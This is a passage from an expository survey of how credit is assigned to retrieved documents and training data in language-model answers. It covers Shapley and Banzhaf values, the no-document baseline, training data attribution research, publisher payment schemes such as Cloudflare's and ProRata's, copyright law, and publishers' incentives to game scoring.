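Under the Shapley value, an owner can gain a larger share by duplicating a document, which is a practical problem because web pages are easy to copy. Two owners of identical documents each get half of the value. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three documents gets a third, so that owner's share rises to two thirds.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, argue that goods that are free to copy need a different notion of fairness. They were designing a market for training data, but the calculation is the same for retrieved documents. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out how much an owner can gain by copying an item. They assume that an item adds less to a larger set (diminishing returns) and that a copy adds nothing to a set that already includes the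 original. Under these assumptions, the owner's total Shapley share never falls as copies are added, and it approaches what the item would be worth alone. The first copy brings the largest gain.

Document B in the original bridge example has a Shapley value of 0.15 when the utility is the probability of the answer, but it would be worth 0.23 alone. Adding one copy of B raises its owner's total to 0.18, and adding many brings it close to 0.23. The value of document A to its owner falls from 0.53 to 0.50 with one copy of B and towards 0.45 with many, although A is still the only document that states when the bridge opened.

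Leave-one-out scores remove this temptation, since copying B reduces its score to zero. But authors can also lose credit when other people copy their work. If another website copies document A, A's leave-one-out score falls from 0.45 to zero, and the copy also scores zero. With Shapley values, the original and the copy get about 0.28 each. CCA allows the system to credit only the copy. None of these methods can identify the author, because they measure a text's effect in the prompt, not its origin.

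Han and colleagues recommend rules that give less weight to what an item adds to small sets. One is the Banzhaf value, which averages an item's contribution over all subsets, weighting them equally. ContextCite's regression would estimate this average, on its log-odds scale, if it had no penalty. In Han and colleagues' example with three owners, the copier's total Shapley share rises from 2 to 2.33 with one copy and 2.5 with two. The Banzhaf total stays at 2 with one copy and falls to 1.5 with two. A copier gains little extra by disguising copies with small changes, provided the altered copies add almost nothing to one another.

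However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the value of the answer. With three identical documents, each gets a quarter. The copier, who owns two of them, still gets half in total, but the honest owner's share falls from a half to a quarter, and the remaining quarter goes to nobody. If the platform rescales the payments to spend the whole budget, the copier gets two thirds again. Any rule that treats identical documents equally and pays out everything has this problem, because each of the three documents must get a third.

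### Splitting a document

Splitting a document can raise or lower its owner's share, depending on the other documents. The table considers two owners who start with half the value each. It shows one owner's total Shapley share after that owner either copies their document or splits it into two parts that are useless without each other.

| What the owner does | The other document is a substitute | The other document is also necessary |
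|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adds a copy | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Splits it in two | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When both original documents are necessary, splitting one creates three necessary documents that each get a third of the value, so the owner of the split document gets two thirds. When the documents are substitutes, splitting one reduces its owner's share to a third. The other document gets the full value unless both parts arrive before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share is two thirds. Copying has the opposite effect to splitting. Copying a necessary document lowers its owner's share, because either copy can replace the other while the other original document remains indispensable. Han and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because jointly necessary documents don't have diminishing returns.

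Under CCA, if an owner splits a necessary document in two, the system must credit both parts. A platform that paid a fixed fee per credited document would therefore pay the owner twice. MaxShapley is less sensitive to splitting. The owner's total credit doesn't change if each part keeps all the support for its own key points.

A platform could avoid most of these effects by treating everything from one owner as a single item. Copying or splitting documents would then not change the calculation, as long as the model wrote the same answers. The platform would need to know who owns each document, but Han and colleagues point out that a person can act under several identities.

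## What deployment-time credit leaves out: the training data

The methods described so far all change the supplied items and keep the model's parameters fixed. ContextCite deletes sentences, Shapley calculations compare subsets of documents, and CCA compares a system's outputs with and without a document in its database. Because what the model learned in training is the same in every comparison, these methods give it no credit.

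The Ostley Bridge hardly shows this, because no model can have learned about it. Suppose instead that a user asks for ten facts about the Brooklyn Bridge. The system retrieves two documents, the model gets nine facts right, and a judge grades the answer 0.9. Without the documents, the same model gets seven right and the judge gives it 0.7. A removal-based method such as the Shapley value then has only the difference to divide:

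$$U(\text{both documents}) - U(\varnothing) = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$$

The other 0.7, more than three quarters of the grade, goes to nobody.

If the two documents together state all nine facts, a support-based method can, by contrast, credit them with all nine, including the seven the model already knew. MaxShapley, for example, would divide 0.9 between the documents. One method therefore gives the documents no credit for the seven overlapping facts and the other gives them full credit, but neither credits the texts from which the model learned those facts.

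The way credit is calculated can also give documents credit for what the model learned in training. In the Amazon experiment, Ye and Yoganarasimhan set the value of having no reviews at zero. This split the summary's whole grade among the reviews, including credit for anything GPT-4o could have written about a well-known product from memory. Rescaling has the same effect. If a platform has ten cents to pay for the Brooklyn Bridge answer and scales the documents' credit of 0.2 up to ten cents, it pays for the documents as if they had supplied the whole answer.

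### The no-document baseline

The grade of 0.7 is a no-document baseline, the score a model gets when it answers without the supplied items. Measuring it takes one extra run per question and is the simplest way to see how well the model can answer from parametric memory alone. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on names taken from Wikipedia passages, and the models could recall roughly half of the names without the passage.

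Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, used this baseline to sort questions into those a model could already answer and those it couldn't. Each model then answered again, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a passage certain to contain the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the main experiment.

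| | No documents | Ordinary search | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it could not answer alone | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Questions it could answer alone | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The documents helped with few of the new questions and ruined many answers that the model would have got right. It could answer 18.5% of the questions alone, so the net effect of ordinary search was

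$$0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 \approx -3 \text{ points}$$

A removal-based method would have a negative total to divide among these documents. Even when the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer, the gain was only 4.2 points. The smaller models answered fewer of the new questions correctly and lost a larger share of the answers they already knew. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of the failures were texts almost unrelated to the passage.

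Strict scoring explains some of this. Accepting wordy or partly matching answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The main experiment also used compressed versions of the models. A passage that contains the right words doesn't always answer the question, although dropping the least relevant passages changed little. The results are weak evidence about the much stronger models now in use, but they show why an operator should measure the baseline before dividing any credit, because the documents may not have improved the answers at all.

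The baseline shows whether a model can answer from memory, but not whether it does so when it has documents, which is harder to determine. When Qwen2.5-7B received a passage containing the answer, it failed on about 42% of the questions it could answer from memory, so the passage evidently changed how it answered.

### Telling recall from reading

Suppose a model learned in training that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, and a retrieved document gives the same year. The model might copy the year from the document or recall it from training, and it would write the same sentence either way. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem.

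Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could distinguish passages a model had seen in training from passages it had not. They fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three that the models had never seen. They kept only the questions that a model could answer without help after the fine-tuning but not before it. They then used scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to classify the passages, on the assumption that removing a familiar passage would have little effect. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

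Fine-tuning also changed the scores. Three of the four methods calculate them from the probability of the answer, and these scores generally fell once the model had learned the material. The ranking of the passages changed too, with agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit whatever the model knows. That is reasonable if credit is for the knowledge a passage contains, but if it is for the difference the passage makes, the score should fall when the model no longer needs it. The near-chance result in telling the sources apart is more damaging, but the labels only record which passages the model had seen in training, and it may still have read the answer from a passage it had already seen. Fine-tuning on a small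 collection may also store knowledge differently from the original training.

Yu and colleagues instead examined the models' internal states. They took 250 short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from after February 2018, which the researchers treated as unseen. They ran the models with and without each passage and compared the internal states at the last token, layer by layer. A simple classifier then used the differences to predict whether a passage was from the older half.

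The classifier was scored by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen familiar passage a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best of three methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Features taken from the generated text and the next-token probabilities added almost nothing to what the internal states provided.

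The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the likelihood methods use only the passage and don't compare two runs. The passages also differ in age, so the classifier might partly be detecting newer subject matter. Most of the signal remained in the three models tested when the passages were matched by topic, but this matching doesn't remove every difference between older and newer writing.

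On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity being confounded with where MIMIR's texts came from. That isn't entirely convincing, since a difference in origin would normally make two groups easier to tell apart. Alternatively, the labels may be wrong for these models, because they refer to the Pile, a public collection of training text, and the models' developers may well have trained on both halves of its Wikipedia section.

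Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify the source of an answer. Yu and colleagues state that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A model that saw a document in training can recall it, but may still use the copy in its context. A document it did not see in training can also lead it to recall something similar.

### Probes and self-reports

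More encouraging evidence comes from Brink and colleagues, who built examples in which only one source was available. They deleted a name from the passage if the model already knew it, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left it in for the model to read. They then trained a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal states, to tell the two situations apart.

The probe reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, and on two other sets of questions it was right 92 to 99% of the time. Wording explains part of this performance. A classifier given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, because known and unknown names tend to occur in different kinds of passage. When the researchers put the right answer in an unrelated passage as a decoy, the best probe's score fell to 0.72.

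The probe also classified answers to questions that a model could answer from either source, the case that matters most for credit. It attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. If that is correct, models usually take an answer from the passage when it is there, even if they could have recalled it. But the figure can't be checked, because nobody knows the true source of these answers, and the probe was trained only on cases with a single source.

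Even if the figure is right, it doesn't determine how to assign credit. A model can read the year 1883 from a document even when it already learned the year in training. The document is then the actual source, but removing it would leave the answer unchanged, because the model would recall the year instead. The probe would credit the document and the leave-one-out score would not. Both would be accurate, because the probe identifies the source the model used and the score measures the effect of removing the document.

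Another option is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined where the model's reply to this question comes from. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, and asked about the source after each model had answered.

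A language model caches intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the researchers edited this cache between the two questions. The model's report never changed when they removed the document or replaced it with another, but it always changed when they copied in the cached results for the question and answer from a run with a different document. For example, they swapped these results between two runs that both answered "Paris", one with a document naming Paris as the capital and the other with a sentence about snow. Each run then reported the other's source, although its own document and the wording of its answer had not changed.

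In this setting, the model's report of its source depends on a trace left by the process of answering, not on rereading the document. That is a better starting point than a guess made afterwards. But the experiment can't show that the reports are accurate, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model first gave the report they expected. They also note that the trace might record that a relevant document was available, rather than that the model used it. A model that would have answered "Paris" without the document still reports the document as its source.

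### Three places to apply the guarantee

CCA compares what a system produces with and without an item, so it does not require finding the actual source. In principle, the item could be a training text. Cohen and Zhang describe three places where the guarantee could apply.

The first is the training algorithm, where Livni and colleagues applied it. The algorithm takes a collection of texts and returns a set of parameters, together with a list of the texts that deserve credit for them. Every answer the model gives would then carry the same list, whether the question was about the Brooklyn Bridge or French cooking. The list would be no use to someone who wants to know who contributed to a particular answer.

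The second is the deployed model, which Cohen and Zhang chose because it is simple to define and ties credit to individual outputs.

The third option is to apply CCA end to end, treating training and answering as one process. CCA would then compare the answer a user received with the one they would have received if a text had been left out of training. This is closest to what the author of a training text would want, because it covers both their text and the answer the user sees. It is also by far the hardest option to achieve. Checking it directly would require retraining the model many times without the text, because training is partly random. The guarantee also has to hold for long sequences of answers, since one set of parameters produces millions of them.

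Researchers in differential privacy have found similar end-to-end guarantees difficult. Cohen and Zhang expect them to be even harder for CCA, because a guarantee for each step doesn't always carry over to the whole, as their two-token example showed. They leave end-to-end CCA for future work.

### Tracing an answer back to training texts

A separate field, training data attribution, tries to estimate the effect of individual training texts, but its estimates come with no guarantees. The ideal experiment is again leave-one-out, which here means training the model without one text and comparing the results. Some methods, including a version of the Shapley value for training data, train many models on different subsets of the data, but this is infeasible for a large language model.

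Influence functions, which DETAIL applies to a small regression, can estimate the result without retraining. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact calculation is too computationally demanding for modern neural networks. The formula uses a gradient for the answer and one for every training text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient has 7 billion entries, and the curvature matrix *H* has about 5 × 10¹⁹.

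Practical methods therefore compress the gradients and approximate *H*. They compute and store a compressed gradient for every training text once, then compare each new answer with the stored gradients. More compression saves space but makes the estimates worse. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, an earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients from storage. LoRIF, which stores each compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices, took 7 seconds.

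These methods now run on large models, but only with a small part of the data used to train one. LoRIF scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four high-end graphics processors, but timed them on 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens in total. Developers often train large models on trillions. The computation required also grows with both the number of training texts and the number of queries (*Influcoder*, 2026). *Influcoder* trains a small, fast model to imitate the rankings that gradients would produce. This model processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable shortcut.

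The accuracy of attribution to training data is hard to check, because nobody knows the true sources of most of what a model learned. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine open models further on these articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked questions whose answers appeared in the articles. An attribution method had to find the right article from the model's response. To make this harder, the researchers added decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the relevant facts.

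The table shows how often each method ranked a correct article in its top ten. Their best method is a ranker trained on examples of responses and their sources. The other column gives the best result from eleven text-search methods for each model and question type.

| How the question was asked | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
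| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

In a collection this small, the source for a plain question can therefore often be found, but only as one of ten candidates, and every method fails on indirect questions. Real training data also repeats facts more widely. Each invented fact came from one article or its rewritten versions, whereas the opening date of the Brooklyn Bridge appears on many pages. Removing any one of those pages would probably have no measurable effect, just as removing one of two duplicate documents changes nothing.

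The ranker looks for the article that best supports the response. It doesn't measure the effect of removing an article, and the researchers warn that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim". The difference between support and cause therefore applies to training data too. Influence functions are meant to estimate causal effects, but nobody can confirm their estimates by retraining at the scale of a full training run.

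### Training a model to name its sources

Because tracing sources afterwards is difficult, a developer could try to train the model to identify them itself. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into the text of each training document so that the model would learn to associate the two. They then fine-tuned the model on questions with answers and identifiers, using only some of the documents, and tested whether it could identify the right document for facts from the others.

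The study used 100,000 artificial documents made of facts about invented people. One document gives Lora Johnston's workplace and facts about three other people, and its identifier combines letters from all four surnames. The model learned to cite documents reasonably well, with little harm to its ability to predict text, but only when the training data included each document several times with the sentences in a different order.

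Each fact in this experiment appeared in exactly one document. With ordinary text, the model would have to choose among many documents, and the method provides no way to decide which one deserves the credit. An identifier also shows only that the model associates a fact with a document, not that the model would have lacked the fact without that document. The approach requires changing the training process, so it can't help with existing models.

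Few studies have changed a model or its training data so that the model can name sources for what it learned in training. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, seven studies did this, while 18 tested whether ordinary models could name such sources.

### Crediting both kinds of data

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) proposes a single citation system for everything an answer draws on, including training data, retrieved documents, databases and software tool outputs. Scholarly citation lets readers check a claim, credits contributors and records where information came from. Silvello argues that work on language models has concentrated on checking claims and neglected credit and provenance, especially for datasets.

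The proposal relies on an older idea called transitive credit. If one work contributed to another, part of any credit for the later work passes back to the earlier one. If a retrieved article relied on a newspaper report, some of the article's credit would go to the newspaper. The model could likewise be credited for the parts of an answer that came from its memory, and that credit could pass back to its training texts. If the model's share of an answer were 0.7 and one encyclopedia accounted for 1% of the model's contribution, the encyclopedia would get 0.007.

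The multiplication is easy, but nobody has a reliable way to find the 1%. Silvello proposes a research agenda rather than a working system, and says that crediting training data is realistic only for open models whose developers have documented that data. Even then, a citation needs details such as a dataset's creator and version, which are often missing.

It is also unclear how to split credit for the answer between the model and the documents. The 0.7 in the Brooklyn Bridge example may not be the model's share, because that share depends on how an otherwise identical model, trained without any text about the bridge, would score with the documents. That model would get no facts right without the documents, but the operator doesn't know its grade with them, which would depend on what they contain.

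Treating the documents as one player and the training texts about the bridge as another gives these Shapley values:

| | Documents state all nine facts | Documents state only the two new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the imaginary model with documents | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Documents' share | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Training texts' share | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In both cases the real model scores 0.7 without the documents and 0.9 with them, so a test that only removes documents can't distinguish the two. If the documents state all nine facts, that test gives them a credit of 0.2, while this division gives them 0.55, because the documents and the training data share credit for the facts they both supply. Leaving out the training data can therefore make the documents' credit too small as well as too large.

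The result also changes with the choice of players. The model learned to read and write from the rest of the training data, and without that data there would be no answer. If it counts as a third player, it gets 0.57 in the first case, leaving only 0.22 for the documents and 0.12 for the texts about the bridge. Measurement cannot settle whether to reward general ability, so a combined system would need a policy on it.

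### Is it reasonable to start with supplied documents?

The practical defence of deployment-time credit is that the operator knows exactly which documents the model received, can remove any of them and rerun the model, and can tie the result to a single answer. None of this is possible for the training data of a typical commercial model. Silvello supports credit for training data but recommends starting with supplied sources, because they are available when the model answers and a citation can point to a stored version.

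Leaving out the training data matters little to readers who only want to check a fact. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake can usually start with the documents, and the no-document baseline will show whether the model makes the same mistake without them.

Partial credit can be arbitrary as well as incomplete, because it depends on where the operator put an author's work. Suppose the model learned seven facts from an encyclopedia in training, and the system then retrieves a blog that repeats them. A support-based method credits the blog for all seven, while a removal-based method credits neither source. If the operator had trained the model on the blog and put the encyclopedia in the database, the support-based method would credit the encyclopedia instead, although neither author had done anything differently.

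The operator can also use this to avoid giving credit. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on document A until the model can give the opening date of the Ostley Bridge without retrieving A. Removing A from the database then changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is zero and deployment-time CCA doesn't require the system to name it. But the company is still using A's information, which is now stored in the model's parameters. In a fine-tuning experiment, Trinh and colleagues found that scores do tend to fall this way. An end-to-end guarantee would close this gap because it would compare the system with one that never had the document in its training data or its database.

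Until something like that exists, an operator can at least publish the no-document baseline with the shares. For the Brooklyn Bridge answer, the operator would report that the documents raised the grade from 0.7 to 0.9. This wouldn't identify any training texts, but it would show readers that the documents account for only 0.2 of the 0.9.

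## Paying and acknowledging sources in deployed systems

Several companies pay publishers, or have announced plans to pay them, for text that their systems retrieve. The schemes differ mainly in what triggers a payment. The trigger can be a crawler fetching a page, the page appearing in search results, a citation, or a judgement that the page contributed to an answer. The later events are better evidence of what a document was worth, but outsiders find them harder to verify.

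### Paying for each crawl

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of websites, began with payment for crawling, launching Pay Per Crawl as a private beta in July 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that site owners can give each AI crawler free access, charge it or block it. It adds that a crawler that has to pay receives a "payment required" message and that Cloudflare collects the money. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, the owner sets one price for all paying crawlers, and a crawler pays again every time it returns to the same page. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) shows that the system was still in testing that December.

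The owner receives the price multiplied by the number of fetches. Because the fee applies to the fetch and not to what happens afterwards, it can also cover text that a company collects for training. But Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's announcement of a change of direction, calls crawling "a crude measure of value". A system might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed.

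In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers for retrieval, when their content appears in its search results, whether or not a model then uses the text. In another, agents buy individual pieces of premium content through You.com as they need them. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta on 30 September in which AI companies report their own uses of publishers' content and Cloudflare handles billing and payouts. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that a separate product, still in closed beta, charges agents for each request.

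Cloudflare lets the market decide what a use is worth. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) describes a system in which owners set a minimum price and crawlers set a maximum bid. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare did not disclose prices for the Ceramic and You.com trials.

### Paying for citations and contributions

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in 2024. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that publishers would divide 80% of the revenue according to the traffic their content drives. Search Engine Journal lists three kinds of traffic that count: visits by people, citations in search answers, and actions by Perplexity's assistant, such as recommending an article after reading a user's calendar. These accounts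 don't give the weight of a citation relative to a visit. Digiday put the initial pool at $42.5 million. The older programme was meant to continue, but Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Perplexity has dropped advertising, which would remove one of that programme's sources of money.

O'Reilly, a technical publisher, has a simpler problem because it already pays royalties for use of its library. Its Answers tool, which became generative in June 2024, summarises and cites books and courses from several publishers on O'Reilly's platform. O'Reilly says it uses retrieval-augmented generation and other techniques to track usage and pay royalties. It doesn't appear to have published how it splits a royalty when one answer draws on several books. One Man and His Blog's *O'Reilly Media* (2025) reports that showing sources in version 2.0 led subscribers to open more titles, more often.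 Acknowledgement can therefore bring in money indirectly when readers have already paid for the source and can open it with one click.

ProRata tries to measure each publisher's contribution. It built Gist, an answer engine that draws on licensed content, and promised content owners half of the revenue (ProRata, 2025). In *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution* (Ellis, 2025), a ProRata executive explained that the company divides this half in proportion to how much of an answer comes from the claims in each partner's content. A bar beside each answer shows the proportions. Like MaxShapley, this method starts from the answer's claims, but the executive didn't explain what happens when two publishers make the same claim, or show that the model needed either publisher.

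Gist began as a proof of concept, and Press Gazette reports that much of ProRata's work has moved to answer engines on publishers' own sites. ProRata announced in *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (June 2026) that BuzzFeed, Sports Illustrated and three other publishers would use its answers and advertising.

Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set the terms, and AI developers buy licences to use the content in answers. Microsoft's announcement, *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*, promises usage reports and payment "on delivered value", a term it doesn't define. Cloud Wars describes the marketplace as a pilot designed with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media.

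Google's test goes furthest towards paying for contribution but is among the least transparent. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays when it judges that content has "significantly" contributed to an answer in Gemini or its AI search features. Participants see a monthly sum with no explanation of how Google calculated it. The test includes about 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

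Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, reports that several small and midsize publishers received about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one participant was on course for more than $1 million a year. Subjects with strong niche interest and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. We can't infer Google's formula from this pattern, because many rules besides a Shapley calculation would reward scarce content, and these subjects may simply attract more questions.

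| Scheme | Latest status found | What earns payment | What the company has explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | private beta in December 2025, changing to Pay Per Use | each fetch | the whole formula |
| Cloudflare Pay Per Use | beta, September 2026 | uses that AI companies report | who reports and who bills |
| Perplexity Comet Plus | announced August 2025 | visits, citations and agent actions | 80% of revenue, divided by traffic |
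| O'Reilly Answers | in use, September 2025 | tracked usage | that it pays royalties |
| ProRata Gist | on publishers' sites, June 2026 | share of the answer's claims | 50% of revenue, divided in proportion |
| Microsoft marketplace | pilot in 2026 | "delivered value" | publishers set the terms |
| Google pilot | early test, September 2026 | judged contribution | a monthly total |

### Ten cents under three rules

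Suppose the Ostley Bridge answer earns 20 cents and the operator sets aside half for the three documents, as ProRata would. The model has cited documents A and B. Over the past month, the operator's crawler fetched document A once, because that page never changes. It fetched document B three times and document C, the market page, six times.

| Rule for dividing ten cents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
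| In proportion to crawls | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Equally among cited documents | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| By Shapley value | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

The Shapley row uses the probability of the original answer as the utility. The crawl rule pays most for the document that contributed nothing. The citation rule excludes document C but pays the same for a guess at the year as for the date itself. Its payments also depend on which documents the model cites. If the model had given the same answer but cited only A, document B's owner would have received five cents less. Payment for retrieval would give each document 3.3 cents.

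A real crawl fee is charged per crawl, not taken from a fixed sum for each answer, so the gap is larger for a popular page. If document A's owner charges one cent for a crawl and the system uses that copy in 1,000 such answers, the owner gets one cent, while the Shapley rule would pay $78.

### Permission, payment and credit in law

Publishing contracts already treat retrieval and training differently. According to Boston College Law Library, the academic publisher Cambridge tells authors they might receive a lump sum if a developer uses their work once to build a model, but continuing royalties if a model draws on it when answering prompts. Digiday reports that Google makes a similar distinction and is willing to pay for controlled access to content, such as archives, but not for learning from it. Some publishers call the distinction false because they fear that an exemption for training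 would let AI companies rely on their work without credit or payment.

US copyright law permits some copying without permission as fair use, depending partly on whether the copying is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. In *Generative AI Training*, a pre-publication report from May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges the works it finds, such as news articles, instead of linking to them. A summary of today's article can replace the article for a reader, so it competes with the article more directly than a model that learned grammar from it. The report is influential but doesn't bind courts.

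In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, neither of which was about retrieval. In an early ruling on retrieval that November, a federal judge in New York let news publishers proceed with their claim that summaries from the AI company Cohere infringed their copyright, but did not decide whether the summaries infringed. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, has sued Google over similar complaints about its AI Overviews, and Google is contesting the suit.

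Crediting a source is rarely enough to make copying its text lawful. A CC-BY licence permits reuse if users credit the source, link to the licence and mention any changes. To copy protected text from an ordinary copyrighted article, an operator needs permission or a legal exception, even if it names the source. In the UK, the exceptions for quotation and news reporting generally require acknowledgement, and the use must also be fair. EU law gives press publishers a right to authorise the reuse of their articles by online services, except for links and very short extracts. Owners decide whether to charge for permission.

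Attribution methods also don't measure what copyright protects. Copyright covers the wording of document A but not the fact that the bridge opened in October 1931. If an answer gives only the year, the operator probably owes document A's author nothing for that sentence, even though document A has by far the highest Shapley value. Copying the full document into a database or a model's input may separately need permission, even if none of the wording appears in the answer. Whether a document contributed to an answer therefore has to be established separately from whether the operator infringed copyright or owes payment.

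Competition regulators have approached the problem through Google's control of search. Abu-Fadel reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has required Google to let publishers keep their content out of generative search features without losing visibility in ordinary results. In January 2026, the authority also proposed that Google take practical steps to attribute publishers' content properly in AI answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a control that lets sites opt out of the generative features. Sites that opt out get no traffic from those features, but Google says the choice won't affect their ranking elsewhere. The European Commission is investigating whether publishers can refuse such uses of their content without losing access to search, and whether Google should compensate them.

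An opt-out strengthens a publisher's position in negotiations but doesn't set a price or guarantee a buyer. A publisher that stays in the answers to be acknowledged may gain few readers. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary 1% of the time. Google called the study's method flawed, according to PPC Land.

### Writing for the scorer

When payment depends on a score, websites have a reason to improve the score directly. Businesses already do this with search engines. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive has compared optimising for AI agents to a new version of that practice. PPC Land describes a growing trade in "answer engine optimization", including a $50-a-month product from the software company HubSpot.

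How a website would respond to being paid depends on the payment rule. A fee for each crawl rewards pages that seem to change often. Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, which should cut wasted visits. But an owner who earns money from each visit has a reason to report trivial edits as important changes. Cloudflare plans to combine owners' signals with its own observations of traffic, which could expose some of these exaggerated reports. A fee for each citation rewards text that attracts citations. Patel and colleagues point to research showing that websites can easily manipulate citations, and in the experiment with Command-R+ described earlier, adding a few words to an unrelated passage was sometimes enough.

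Payment for contribution is harder to exploit, but it doesn't prevent a site from taking someone else's facts. The guidebook that dated the Ostley Bridge only to the years between the wars would get 0.7 cents out of ten under MaxShapley. If its publisher read document A and added the sentence "The bridge opened in October 1931", the guidebook would fully support the answer and its payment would rise to 4 cents. Document A's payment would fall from 6.7 cents to 4, and document B's from 2.7 to 2, although users would get the same answer. Copyright wouldn't stop this, because the publisher took only a fact and wrote its own sentence.

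Some of what publishers write to score well also helps human readers, such as a plain statement of an opening date. Publishers can also use Ceramic's reports to learn what people want to know. The reports list the most common queries that led to a publisher's content, the snippet shown and its average rank. A site could use the same reports to find questions where copying an answer would be profitable. Rewarding whoever published a fact first would discourage such copying, but the platform would need reliable publication dates, and sites paid by date would have a reason to falsify them.

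### The operator's interest in a cheap rule

Operators have incentives too, most obviously to keep down the cost of the calculation. Exact Shapley values for eight product reviews cost Ye and Yoganarasimhan about $1.30 per question. If an operator set aside ten cents per answer for sources, calculating their shares this way would cost thirteen times as much as paying them. Counting citations costs almost nothing, so an operator may prefer it even if everyone agrees it is less accurate.

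A rule can also save the operator money by paying sources less. Suppose an operator pays only for "significant" contributions and sets the threshold at a quarter of the answer's value. Document B's share is 22%, so its owner gets nothing. Over a million similar answers, the owner would lose about $22,000. The operator keeps that money unless it passes it on to the other sources, and the owner can't tell whether the payments are missing because the threshold is high or because there is little interest in the document.

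An AI company that pays for each use of a source saves money whenever it fails to report one, and it has a reason to retrieve a free page instead of a better one that charges. Sharing a fixed percentage of revenue reduces this conflict of interest. ProRata owes content partners half of Gist's revenue however it divides the money among them, so it has little to gain from undercounting any one partner's claims. An operator could still favour partners it wants to keep, but the total it owes is easier to check against its accounts.

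### Responsibility for false documents

Methods for crediting sources can also identify the documents that caused a false answer. Researchers who study attacks on retrieval systems often do this by removing documents and checking whether the answer changes. An operator can then delete a planted document or stop paying its owner. If payment depended only on influence, the owner would instead be rewarded for changing the answer.

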